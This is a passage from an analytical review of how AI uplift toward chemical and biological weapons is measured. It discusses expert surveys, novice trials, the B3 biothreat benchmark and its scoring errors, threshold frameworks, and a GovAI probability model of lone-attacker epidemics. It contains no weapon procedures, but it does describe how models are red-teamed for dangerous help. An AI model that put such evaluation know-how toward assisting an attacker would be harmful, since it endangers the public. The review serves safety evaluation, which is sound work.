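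Novices with AI got further, but no more of them finished than without it, which is roughly what one would expect of an accelerator. The evidence is weak because only nine people in the whole trial completed the sequence. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered novices slightly or helped them considerably. The trial included no experts, so it cannot show whether they would have gained more.

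Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. This comparison somewhat favours the novices, since the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Even so, AI did much more to narrow the gap between novices and experts on these tasks.

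The AI models on their own often scored higher than the novices using them. This weakens the argument that AI is of little use without a skilled operator, at least for questions that someone can answer at a desk. It also suggests that the novices could have gained more by using the models better.

Bajema and Zarka's slogan therefore needs qualifying by stage. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise concludes that the gain from AI may be much larger for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It also says that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers, which fits Bajema and Zarka's remarks about mid-level actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an ongoing debate about whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables novices,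 and notes that chemical risks have been studied less than biological ones. Bajema and Zarka also had the fewest respondents on chemical weapons.

### How much weight the survey can bear

With 17 respondents, each person counts for almost six percentage points. If 12 agreed with a statement, agreement in the sample would be 71%, but among all such experts it could plausibly be from about 47% to 87%. This range assumes a random sample, which the survey did not have. The authors chose whom to approach, and the respondents decided whether to take part and which questions to answer. People who advise governments may share assumptions that academic biologists or AI engineers would dispute.

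The results are harder to judge because the published summary uses phrases such as "most respondents" and "strong consensus" without percentages, so a reader cannot tell a narrow majority from near-unanimity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists other common weaknesses of expert surveys, including framing effects, where a question's wording influences the answer, and anchoring, where people stay too close to the first figure or idea they meet. There is some sign that these respondents thought for themselves. For instance, they considered it an overstatement that AI could automate "most stages" of chemical production.

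The panels were not unusually small for this field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* drew on 46 experts, and the institute called it the largest study of expert views on how LLMs might enable the use of biological weapons. Its results raise a more serious doubt about expert opinion than panel size does. Most participants expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

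The same experts had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at a median of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. This fivefold increase is hard to reconcile with the view of Bajema and Zarka's interviewees that AI does not fundamentally change the situation for biological weapons. But the two groups answered different questions, and the forecasters might have lowered their estimate if they had known how soon a model would pass the test.

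Bajema and Zarka limited their study to the next five to ten years to help officials set priorities and to avoid speculation. Yet ten years is a long time for AI, and experts who misjudge the next few months cannot be relied on to forecast the next decade. Some of the reasons behind the assessment should last longer than others, since a better chatbot will still not supply nuclear material but may make fewer of the errors that currently mislead novices. The authors accept that their assessment could soon change, and they name developments that would weaken it, such as robots able to do hands-on work and models that match or exceed human knowledge in every field.

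They defend the method on the grounds that there are few historical cases or robust datasets on the use of AI in weapons development, and that much of the literature is speculative. Anterola and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to set numerical risk thresholds for AI. They could calculate provisional figures for cyberattacks, where there are records of past incidents, but judged the evidence on biological risks too thin.

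The lack of data is a good reason to consult experts, but their judgements should still be reported precisely. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more rigorous procedure. Experts first make their own estimates, each with a range of uncertainty, and then discuss them in a Delphi study, which collects judgements over several rounds. They follow a protocol designed to reduce overconfidence and practise on simple calibration exercises, while experienced forecasters question their reasoning. Estimates in this form are easier to check against later events than a phrase like "modest aid".

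More rigorous elicitation would not by itself keep experts up to date with the models, but surveying the same panel repeatedly would at least show how its members' opinions change. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, written after a meeting that Bajema's own centre convened in April 2026, the authors observe that AI companies may be the first to recognise a new capability, but that weapons experts are needed to judge when it becomes a security risk. A panel that included both weapons experts and people from AI companies would be less likely to rate models that are already out of date.

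Bajema and Zarka recommend establishing a baseline for the relevant capabilities and testing a wide range of models frequently. Analysts could then replace opinions with test results in many cells of the grid, if someone first turns the grid's short phrases into questions a model can answer.

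## From use-cases to test questions: the Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework

The short phrases in Bajema and Zarka's grid are too vague to put to a chatbot. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to break an attack down into questions that a model can answer. It is the first of three papers from December 2025 by researchers at two private companies, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group. The trial version of the framework covers only weapons made with bacteria. It produced the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, or B3, a set of 1,010 prompts, which are the exact words a tester gives to a model.

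The Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework starts from several criticisms of older benchmarks. Most consist of a long list of unconnected questions and report the share a model answers correctly. A model could fail three-quarters of the list and still be dangerous if the quarter it got right explained one task in full. Older benchmarks also made no allowance for attackers of different ability, and they left out non-biological work, such as choosing a target or avoiding the police.

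### Five levels, from category to prompt

The framework has five levels, and each prompt belongs to a query, a task, an element and a category. The banknote entries below are invented.

| Level | What it adds | Banknote example | Number in the bacterial framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | A broad area of activity | Printing | 9 |
| Element | A part of that activity | Making trial prints | 27 |
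| Task | Something the actor has to do | Find out why a print is faulty | 117 |
| Query | A question the actor might ask | Why are the colours out of line? | 1,361 |
| Prompt | The exact words for the model | The same question, with details of the printer and a request for a step-by-step answer | 1,010 |

The team drafted the categories and elements, and ten biosecurity specialists corrected the draft. The nine categories start with the decision to seek a biological weapon, continue through acquisition, production and delivery, and end with secrecy, which matters at every stage. The team calls the result a "schema" rather than a threat chain because attackers may take alternative routes or return to earlier steps. It included the decision to seek a weapon because access to a model could make people more confident of success, a possibility Batalis had already raised. Including that decision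 partly answers Bajema and Zarka's complaint that analysts neglect intent.

The same ten specialists listed the tasks and recorded whether each was essential or only helpful, whether it depended on the attacker's objective or route, whether it was technical or operational, and how much AI might help with it. They left out tasks common to many kinds of terrorism and anything they expected to change within about five years. The five-year rule means the list doesn't need constant revision, but it may exclude new methods that AI makes possible.

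Seven experts and eight non-experts then wrote 2,991 queries, about 26 per task. At least three people worked on each task, or five where the specialists expected AI to help extensively. The team removed queries that made no sense or that people could easily answer without AI, and merged duplicates. It also set aside questions about terrorism in general and a few that already read like prompts. This left 1,361 queries.

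For the last level, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from web-based prompt writing, red-team exercises and existing benchmarks. It kept about one in seven after removing duplicates, checking quality and testing whether a good answer would indicate uplift.

The uplift test uses conventional search as the baseline for choosing prompts. A prompt qualified if search could not easily answer it, because the information might not be online, the answer required further analysis, finding it would take a long time, or the search gave a wrong answer. Long searches count because the framework treats time saved as one kind of uplift, whereas the banknote analyst did not.

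### Attackers, students and the same question

A state weapons programme might ask a model about production on an industrial scale, while a small extremist cell might need help making anything at all. Ackerman and colleagues wanted to include unskilled attackers because they considered this group more likely to attempt an attack and to benefit from AI. Since they could not recruit real attackers, they had graduate students and others with little or no biological training write some of the queries. They also planned red-team exercises in which participants with different skills would play attackers.

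The people who write the questions therefore take actors into account. But the published results are not broken down by type of actor, so, like Stewart's ratings, they do not distinguish novices from states. To assess a particular use-case with B3, an analyst would first have to select the prompts that the actor in that use-case might plausibly need.

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework paper acknowledges that unskilled attackers also make the dual-use problem harder, because their questions may be identical to a student's. The framework ties each question to a task in an attack rather than trying to guess who is asking, and experts later judge how hazardous the model's answer would be if anyone could read it. An innocent-looking question can therefore stay in the set without counting heavily against a model that gives a harmless answer.

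Refusals can only improve a model's result. A model that refused all 1,010 prompts would appear perfectly safe, even if it also refused to help every biology student. None of the measures accounts for the harm of refusing legitimate users, so a developer would still have to ask, as Stewart does, whether a restriction is proportionate.

### Running the benchmark on one model

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tried B3 on one open-source model, which they considered comparable to leading commercial ones. They do not date the model, but it cannot be newer than December 2025. It refused about 8.1% of the prompts, and they withhold its name because it refused so few. The testers had deliberately kept refusals low to have more answers to rate, so an ordinary user might see more refusals.

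Fifteen experts rated the 942 usable answers. Some were microbiologists, and others knew about biological weapons or the covert operations of terrorists and states. Each rated roughly 200 to 400 answers, which works out at three to six ratings per answer. They scored accuracy, completeness and hazard from 0 to 10. The hazard score is called "safety" in the paper, although a high score means danger. The experts also rated how novel each answer was and how likely a user would be to accept it.

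The authors set a cautious threshold of 6 and a tolerant one of 8.

| Measure | Average score | Answers at 6 or above | Answers at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| Either hazardous, or both accurate and complete | – | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| Hazardous, accurate and complete | – | 10.0% | 1.0% |

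The model was usually right but seldom thorough. On the experts' scale, a completeness score of 4 means an answer has some of the relevant steps but is unlikely to be enough to carry out the task. The paper treats the last two rows as upper and lower bounds on the risk. It concludes that the model posed a relatively low risk and gives it an overall grade of B+ at the cautious threshold and A− at the tolerant one.

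Some of the published figures need correcting before anyone reuses them. The paper reports cautious values for the "either" measure in each category, ranging from 75.9% to 94.4%, which cannot average 47.6%. These values also contradict the measure's definition. In the first category, 17.9% of answers reached the hazard threshold and 32.9% reached the completeness threshold, so at most 50.8% could qualify, but the paper gives 90.2%. The category values may include accurate answers whether or not they were complete. The F grades that every category receives on this measure are therefore unreliable.

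The formula for the combined risk score also appears to contain an error. As printed, it is

score = (1 − acceptance penalty) × (1 + novelty boost) × (5 × hazard) × (accuracy × completeness ÷ 2)

and the authors then reduce the score according to the refusal rate. Without the adjustments, the average ratings would give 17.2 × 17.4, or about 298. The reported average is 32.8, and the thresholds are 55 and 70. Adding the last two terms instead of multiplying them gives about 35, on a scale that ends at 100, so addition is probably what the authors used. In that case neither part can contribute more than 50 points, and an answer needs some hazard as well as some useful content to pass 55, unless the novelty boost lifts it.

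A more serious problem is that the overall grade has the same weakness the authors found in older benchmarks. About 94 answers were hazardous, accurate and complete at the cautious threshold. With an average of nine prompts per task, these answers could be spread thinly over the whole schema or cover every prompt for about ten tasks. The second pattern would be much more worrying, but both would produce the same 10%. The authors could check which pattern occurred, because every prompt belongs to a task, but they publish results only for the nine categories. The percentages for one category imply that it has only about 18 answers, so a single answer moves its result by more than five percentage points.

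### What a score says about a use-case

A B3 score covers some of the seven parts of a use-case. It measures the system's contribution and identifies the stage at which that contribution occurs. It also gives some information about the baseline, because conventional search handles the prompts badly. But that baseline depends on who did the searching. A scientist with a well-stocked library and helpful colleagues might have found the same answer without AI.

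The score also covers only the text of the answers, since nobody in the pilot tried to act on one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that existing evaluations arguably miss important physical bottlenecks, and that tests with human participants are probably needed to settle the matter.

B3 may be better suited to comparing models than to measuring how dangerous a single model is. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that a developer rerun it before each release and decide in advance which drop in grade would stop the release. The prompts have no answer key, so the scores depend on judgement, and the comparison would be fairer if the same experts rated both versions of the model without knowing which was which. The lack of a key also means that developers cannot train a model on the correct answers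 and that a leaked copy of the benchmark would be less useful to an attacker.

### From a scenario to a threshold

B3's thresholds are points on a rating scale, whereas Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) works towards its thresholds from threat scenarios. The lab tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025, including GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, so its results describe models that are now more than a year old.

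The framework begins with three elements of a threat. The deployment environment is where and how people can use the model. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, and the enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to occur. In a use-case, these correspond roughly to the AI system, the actor and the contribution.

The analyst combines the three to identify outcomes that nobody should accept, which the laboratory calls red lines, and concrete scenarios that could lead to them, which it calls yellow lines. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine release with monitoring. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or release until the risk is under control.

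To apply this to biology, the analyst needs a capability that a test can measure. One capability the laboratory tested is finding mistakes in a biological protocol, since reliable help with this could lower the technical barrier for an attacker. The analyst then has to set the threshold at which a model's performance becomes a concern. One option is to set it where the model makes fewer mistakes than human experts on the same test.

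Such a threshold would be easy to check and explain, but it would leave out most of the scenario it came from. It would be the same for every user, and for both an open model that anyone can modify and a closed one behind safeguards. It would also compare the model with experts rather than with the user, and a novice might gain a lot from a model that falls well short of expert performance. Crossing the threshold would be a signal to look more closely rather than the point at which uplift begins, which fits the laboratory's description of yellow lines as early warning indicators.

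Shanghai AI Lab treats its biological and chemical results with similar caution. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone, and it wanted more detailed threat modelling before claiming anything further. It had reservations about multiple-choice tests because a model only has to recognise the right answer, while a person at the bench has to come up with it. It also acknowledged that its testers made only limited efforts to elicit the models' best performance. A determined user might get more out of the same model, so a green-zone result may understate the risk.

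### What decomposition loses

Splitting a pathway into questions makes it testable, but an attacker has to combine the answers. Suppose a banknote forger needs ten correct answers in a row from a model that gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten correct answers is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A forger who noticed and corrected half of the errors would have a chance of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, but the model's benchmark score would be 90% in both cases.

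Benchmark writers also do part of the user's work by dividing the problem into tasks and asking clear questions, which a novice may be unable to do. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that this difference matters.

Ackerman and colleagues reply that their structure keeps the connections that an ordinary list loses. They imagine two models that are each given 100 questions, divided into ten groups that measure different aspects of risk. One model answers four questions correctly in every group, and the other answers every question correctly in five groups and none in the rest. The second has the higher total, 50 against 40, but which is more dangerous depends on what the five groups measure. Grouping the questions reveals this difference, but it does not show whether a model can keep track of a project from one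 group to the next.

*BioVeil MATRIX*, a May 2026 study of AI agents in biology, makes a related criticism. It credits the framework with moving beyond tests of knowledge towards realistic threats, but finds it still centred on tasks, with no explicit scale for how far a model's help escalates and no coverage of misuse pathways from start to finish. This is a little harsh on the schema, which does cover an attack from the first decision to its execution. The criticism is fairer to make of the scoring, which gives answers about essential tasks no more weight than answers about merely helpful ones, even though the specialists had recorded which tasks were essential.

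One remedy is to match tasks to the individual steps of a single route to harm, so that the results together indicate whether a model could complete the route. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, recommends this approach. It tests AI agents with access to tools, and according to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, leading models matched or outperformed PhD biologists on well-documented procedures. However, such a benchmark is less broad and provides little evidence about attackers who take another route.

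Ackerman and colleagues accept that a benchmark can't test for kinds of help that nobody thought to ask about. As far as they know, nobody who worked on the framework has planned or carried out a biological attack, so they had to reason from past cases, and a motivated attacker may find a route they missed. They tried to compensate by recruiting specialists who had assessed real threats for governments or studied them as scholars. They also leave out specialised biological design tools and automated laboratories, and say that later versions must pay more attention to models that act on their own. Because of these gaps, they want developers to combine benchmarks with red-teaming, in which a tester can follow up an unexpected answer.

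They also point out that because the architecture is explicit, other researchers can criticise it and replace one task without rebuilding the rest. In practice, few people can do so. Only vetted users can see the ordered list of 117 tasks, since it could serve as a blueprint for an attack, and the public version withholds the details of four of the nine categories. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the search for missing use-cases to a small group, many of whom may have the same training as the people who wrote the list.

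## One use-case turned into a probability: the GovAI estimate for lone attackers

A B3 grade shows how hazardous a model's answers are, but a government may also want to know how much more likely the model makes an attack. Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance, tried to calculate this for a single use-case in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He estimated that if AI systems passed two particular tests, the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1% a year, and expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year.

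GovAI's web summary of the same work, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives different figures, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The summary is undated, but the full report is probably later because it cites work from September 2025. The full report is also the only version that sets out the inputs, so its figures are better to use.

### A narrow scenario

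The attackers in Righetti's estimate are one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. They want to cause an epidemic, which he defines as an outbreak of a contagious disease that leads to more than 10,000 extra deaths within three years.

He places this scenario in a larger scheme that sorts biological misuse by actor (five categories), agent (five), means of acquisition (four) and route to harm (four). This gives 400 combinations, though many would make little sense. His estimate covers two of the 400, one for non-experts and one for highly skilled individuals.

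He chose epidemics because they could kill far more people than most other biological attacks. He chose lone attackers because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. Choosing lone attackers makes the case atypical, because the same AI system might add much less for a state with its own laboratories.

Righetti names the three barriers facing attackers after the AI capabilities that would lower them: Virus Discovery, AI Lab Coach and AI Ops Coach. His main scenario assumes that AI lowers the last two. He defines the necessary capabilities by test results instead of naming a model, so the estimate still applies when a new model comes out. For AI Lab Coach, the result is a randomised trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates who complete a demanding laboratory task by ten percentage points. For AI Ops Coach, the result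 is a satisfactory rating from a panel of judges for plans that graduates made with AI.

The scenario is hypothetical. The trial with 153 novices, which used models from mid-2025, found no gain of that size.

### Where the inputs come from

Righetti multiplies six numbers:

deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

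"People" means those with enough money for the project, divided into three groups by education. Operational success covers everything an attacker has to do outside the laboratory. The attempt rate is the share of capable people who would try in a given year.

No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic, so Righetti could not take these numbers from past attacks. He combined historical cases of related crimes with expert elicitation and reference-class forecasting, which starts from how often similar events have happened and adjusts for the differences.

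Righetti uses attempts to assassinate US presidents as one reference class for operational success. Two of the 32 plots since the Second World War at least injured the president, and he treats this rate of about 6% as a lower bound because presidents are so well protected. Another reference class is a set of 23 elaborate heists, of which 18 succeeded. This 78% success rate serves as an upper bound because the thieves had more resources than a lone attacker and studies of heists may favour the successful ones. The range from 6% to 78% excludes very little, and where the estimate falls within it depends on Righetti's judgement.

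For laboratory success he relied more on experts, through the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which also included 22 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The answers show why persistence matters. The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months of work, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. But most people give up. Righetti assumes that of those who spend a month on such a project, 32% continue for three months, 16% for six months and 8% for a year. So 16% stop between three and six months, 8% stop between six months and a year, and 8% go on for longer:

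0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7% ≈ 1%

This figure agrees with the 1% that Righetti uses for graduates. More than half of it comes from the few people who persist for a year. An AI system that helped only those people would therefore add little to the overall rate. To raise the rate much, it would have to help people succeed within the first few months, before most of them stop.

Righetti gave the survey much less weight for the attempt rate. Respondents put it at about 1 to 100 per million for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology. He found some of the answers unreasonably high, so he treated the survey as an upper bound and used 0.3 per million. His reference classes pointed to lower values, but they are incomplete because authorities do not publish every plot they stop. Some specialists told him that the true rate of one kind of biological crime was more than 30 times the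 public figure.

The chance that a release becomes an epidemic is the hardest input for an outsider to check. Survey respondents split into two camps on a key part of the question, and Righetti relied largely on private conversations with experts instead. He multiplied three rough probabilities (40%, 50% and 80%) to get 16%, which he rounded to 20%. To estimate deaths per epidemic, he could draw on a long record of natural outbreaks.

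### The calculation step by step

The table shows his central values before and after AI passes the two tests, with the products worked out from them.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could do it | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 26,000 → 520,000 |
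| Attempts per million of them a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected releases a year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0003 → 0.0104 |

Without AI, the three groups together are expected to cause 0.0079 releases a year. One in five releases becomes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16%. With AI, the total is 0.0568 releases and the chance is 1.1%. Righetti's published figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because he reports the median of a Monte Carlo simulation, which picked a value for each input at random from its plausible range, multiplied the values and repeated this 100,000 times.

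Two details of the published tables can mislead anyone who repeats the calculation. The tables label operational success as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the main text defines it as the share who succeed, and only the second definition gives totals close to his. According to the text, he also raised the figure for novices to 50%, but the tables use 26%. With 50%, the chance without AI would barely change, at 0.19%, but the chance with AI would be about 2%.

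The second discrepancy matters more with AI because AI changes who the likely attackers are. Biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk in the first calculation and about a fifth in the second. Science graduates account for 60% of the risk in the second, because there are so many of them that a ten-point gain adds half a million capable people.

Only part of the increase follows from the laboratory trial that defines the scenario. If graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% and nothing else changes, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that AI would help the other two groups in the laboratory, which raises the chance to 0.69%. Finally, he doubles the attempt rate for graduates and other people, because more of them might try if they knew that AI had improved their chances, and this raises the yearly chance of an epidemic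 to 1.1%.

In this order, the trial result accounts for about a third of the increase and the doubled attempt rate for almost half. Without the laboratory gains, doubling the attempt rate would have added only 0.04 percentage points. A developer who ran the trial and got the result Righetti describes would still have to assume most of the increase.

### Expected deaths

Righetti puts deaths per epidemic at 2.5 million. His published totals are 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it. These totals are averages over many years. In about 99 years out of 100 there would be no such epidemic, and in the remaining year it might kill millions.

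The published totals are medians of the simulation, so they are lower than the totals from multiplying the central values, about 3,900 and 28,000. A few simulated results with very high death tolls raise the average a lot but barely change the median. Someone who compares the risk with the cost of a safeguard needs the average. If the results without AI follow a log-normal distribution, which is common for such skewed quantities, the width of Righetti's range implies an average of about 9,000 deaths a year, more than four times the median.

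He also values the 12,000 additional deaths at $8.75 million each, a figure that a US government agency uses in cost-benefit analysis. The total is about $100 billion a year. It excludes illness, lost schooling and economic damage, and is also based on medians.

In a second scenario, AI also lowers the Virus Discovery barrier. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 because Righetti assumes each epidemic would be four times as deadly.

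### Reviewers and ranges

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to review a draft and give their own estimates. He paid them and suggested that they spend about five hours on it. Their medians were close to his:

| | Righetti | All 11 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance without AI | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Yearly chance with AI | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
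| Expected deaths without AI | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Expected deaths with AI | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The figures in brackets are 90% ranges. The reviewers' probability estimates of 0.1% and 0.6% match those in the web summary, so the estimates in the two published versions differ no more than Righetti's differ from his reviewers'.

The agreement supports the estimate less strongly than it seems to. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and figures before they answered, which may have anchored them, and a detailed scenario can make an event seem more likely than it is. Individual reviewers also disagreed more than the medians suggest. For some inputs, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. The six experts expected AI to increase the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, whereas Righetti expected an increase to almost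 a million.

The probabilities with and without AI share most of their inputs, so their ratio is more reliable than either probability. If the attempt rates were all ten times as high as Righetti thinks, both probabilities would be about ten times as high, and AI would still multiply the risk by about seven. The ratio still depends on how AI affects laboratory success and the attempt rate. The upper end of the range without AI, 1.4%, is higher than the central estimate with AI, but because of the shared inputs, this doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

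Righetti attributes the width of the ranges mainly to two inputs: the attempt rate among biologists with doctorates and the small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic. Raising this attempt rate from 0.03 to 3 per million, his full range, increases the yearly chance without AI from 0.05% to 1.2% if the other inputs stay at their central values. Raising the same group's chance of laboratory success from 5% to 50%, also its full range, increases the yearly chance only from 0.07% to 0.34%.

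The most influential input in the calculation without AI is thus intent, which no test of an AI system can measure. This makes Bajema and Zarka's complaint that analysts neglect intent especially relevant. Righetti does include intent, but he has little evidence for his estimate of it, and he suggests that governments may have private information that would help.

He also varied two inputs for science graduates. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only the graduates' laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their attempt rate to 1 per million. When he raised both, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year.

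### Walsh's chain of six steps

Matthew Walsh, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, had considered a similar calculation in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) and doubted that it would work. He describes each scenario by its steps, probability and consequence, and compares it with the same scenario with an actor who also has AI. The difference between the two is the uplift. In the paper's February 2024 version, a scenario has six steps, from forming the intention to carrying out the attack. The scenario's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, as in the banknote example.

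Walsh rates the first three steps as likely to succeed, the next two as unlikely and the last as intermediate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Their product is about 0.0065. If AI doubles the fourth probability to 0.2, the product doubles to 0.013, whereas making the first three steps certain would raise it only to 0.010. This supports Walsh's advice to concentrate on AI that helps with the difficult steps.

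Walsh recommended relative ratings for the steps, such as low, medium and high, rather than numbers. He thought the data were missing and that tests of a few scenarios would struggle to keep up with new AI systems. Such ratings are easier to defend than Righetti's percentages, but they can hide a large change. If AI raised the probability of a step from 0.05 to 0.15, an expert might call it "low" both times, although the chance of the whole scenario would triple. With numbers, readers can also see which assumption produces the result, as with the doubled attempt rate.

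### When steps depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each one assumes success at all the earlier steps. Anterola and colleagues define the steps of their biological chain this way and note that the product is then exact. Analysts go wrong when they estimate each step for people in general and multiply the results as if the steps were independent.

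Righetti gives an example of a procedure with 14 difficult steps, where a careful person fails at each step 3% of the time. Multiplying the success rates gives a 0.97¹⁴, or about 65%, chance of completing the whole procedure. He points out that this is probably too low, because someone who has completed ten steps is likely to be better than average at the eleventh.

An AI tool that helps with several steps is another reason that success at one step is linked to success at the others. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) compares the abilities of ESM3, an AI model for proteins, with a chain of seven steps and finds that it could make four of them easier. Suppose that half the people who try a tool of this kind use it well and have a 0.9 chance of success at each of three steps, while the other half use it badly and have a 0.1 chance. An analyst who used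 the correct average of 0.5 for each step but treated the steps as independent would calculate 0.5³, or 12.5%. The correct figure is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%, almost three times as high.

Dependence can also lead to an overestimate. In the banknote example, suppose that ten of 1,000 amateurs succeed in printing. These ten are unusually capable, and half of them then manage to pass the notes. An AI system helps 90 more amateurs print notes, but they are ordinary people with a 20% chance of passing them. Of the 100 who can now print, 5 + 18 = 23 complete the chain. An analyst who kept the old rate of one half would expect 50.

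Righetti's calculation has the same problem at the operational step. Without AI, the few novices who succeed in the laboratory are probably talented and persistent, so he gives them a higher operational success rate than novices in general. When AI helps more people get that far, they will be less exceptional, and the rate should fall. But the AI in his scenario also helps with operations, which should raise it. He assumes the two effects roughly cancel, so he leaves the rate unchanged. The assumption is reasonable, but it means the AI Ops Coach test does not appear as a separate change in the numbers, so a developer could not use them to work out how much that capability contributes by itself.

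Some stages offer more than one route, and an actor needs only one to work. Anterola and colleagues treat such a stage as a choice between alternatives instead of another factor in the product. If two independent routes have chances of 0.1 and 0.2 and the actor can try both, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Doubling the first route's chance to 0.2 raises this to 0.36, so a large improvement in one route can make a modest difference to the stage.

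### What the estimate leaves out

The calculation excludes states and organised groups, which have more people and money than Righetti's attackers. It also excludes accidental releases, threats, theft and weapons that do not spread from person to person. It focuses more on AI spreading existing skills to more people than on what the most capable actors could newly achieve. Righetti therefore suggests reading the estimate as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems that reach his thresholds.

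But the estimate is a lower bound only for systems without new safeguards. Righetti deliberately left out measures that developers or governments might take in response, to show how much they could help. Restrictions on access to a model, or better checks elsewhere in the chain, would reduce several of the inputs.

This estimate can't be scaled up to cover the whole biological domain, because each type of actor needs its own inputs. For a state, the attempt rate depends on political decisions and laboratory success may already be high, so AI could have a small effect on the probability and a large one on the consequences. For many types of actor, the evidence would be even thinner than it is for lone attackers.

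Estimating each case separately and adding the results would not be enough either, because someone considering two kinds of weapon will usually pursue only one and could be counted twice. If AI makes one route easier, some people will switch to it from another, so part of the increase in the first case should appear as a decrease in the second. Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks would need separate models with different steps, and Righetti's calculation provides no information about any of them.

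## Fixed scenarios tested on people: Amazon's study in four domains

Righetti had to assume how much AI would raise an attacker's chances, and his calculation covers only one kind of biological attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) tested a model's effect on people in all four CBRN domains. More than 500 non-experts wrote attack plans, some with an AI model and some with only a search engine. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written with AI. The model's help was large enough to count as "material uplift" only in the radiological domain.

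The study came from Amazon, which was testing the unnamed model before release, and Nemesys Insights, one of the two companies behind the B3 benchmark. Amazon's safety framework sets its threshold at a model that gives non-experts material uplift, beyond public research and tools, towards reliably producing and using a CBRN weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised that threshold because it did not define material uplift. Amazon's study defines the term and sets rules for who takes part and what they plan. It calls the definition and rules the Threshold Exceedance Criteria.

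### Fixing the use-case in advance

Gupta and colleagues settled almost every part of the use-case before anyone began to plan.

| Part | How the study fixed it |
|---|---|
| Actor | A non-expert within set limits of education, playing an attacker described in a one-page profile |
| Goal | Stated in the scenario |
| AI system | One unreleased model |
| Contribution | Help with creating a plan or improving one |
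| Stage | A threat chain for each domain |
| Baseline | A conventional search engine |
| Consequence | At least 100 casualties, except in the nuclear scenario |

Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological domains needed at least one college-level course in the relevant science but could not have a degree in it. The nuclear domain had no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science. The study excluded complete beginners from the other three domains because they could not act on a model's advice, and experts because they could plan an attack without it.
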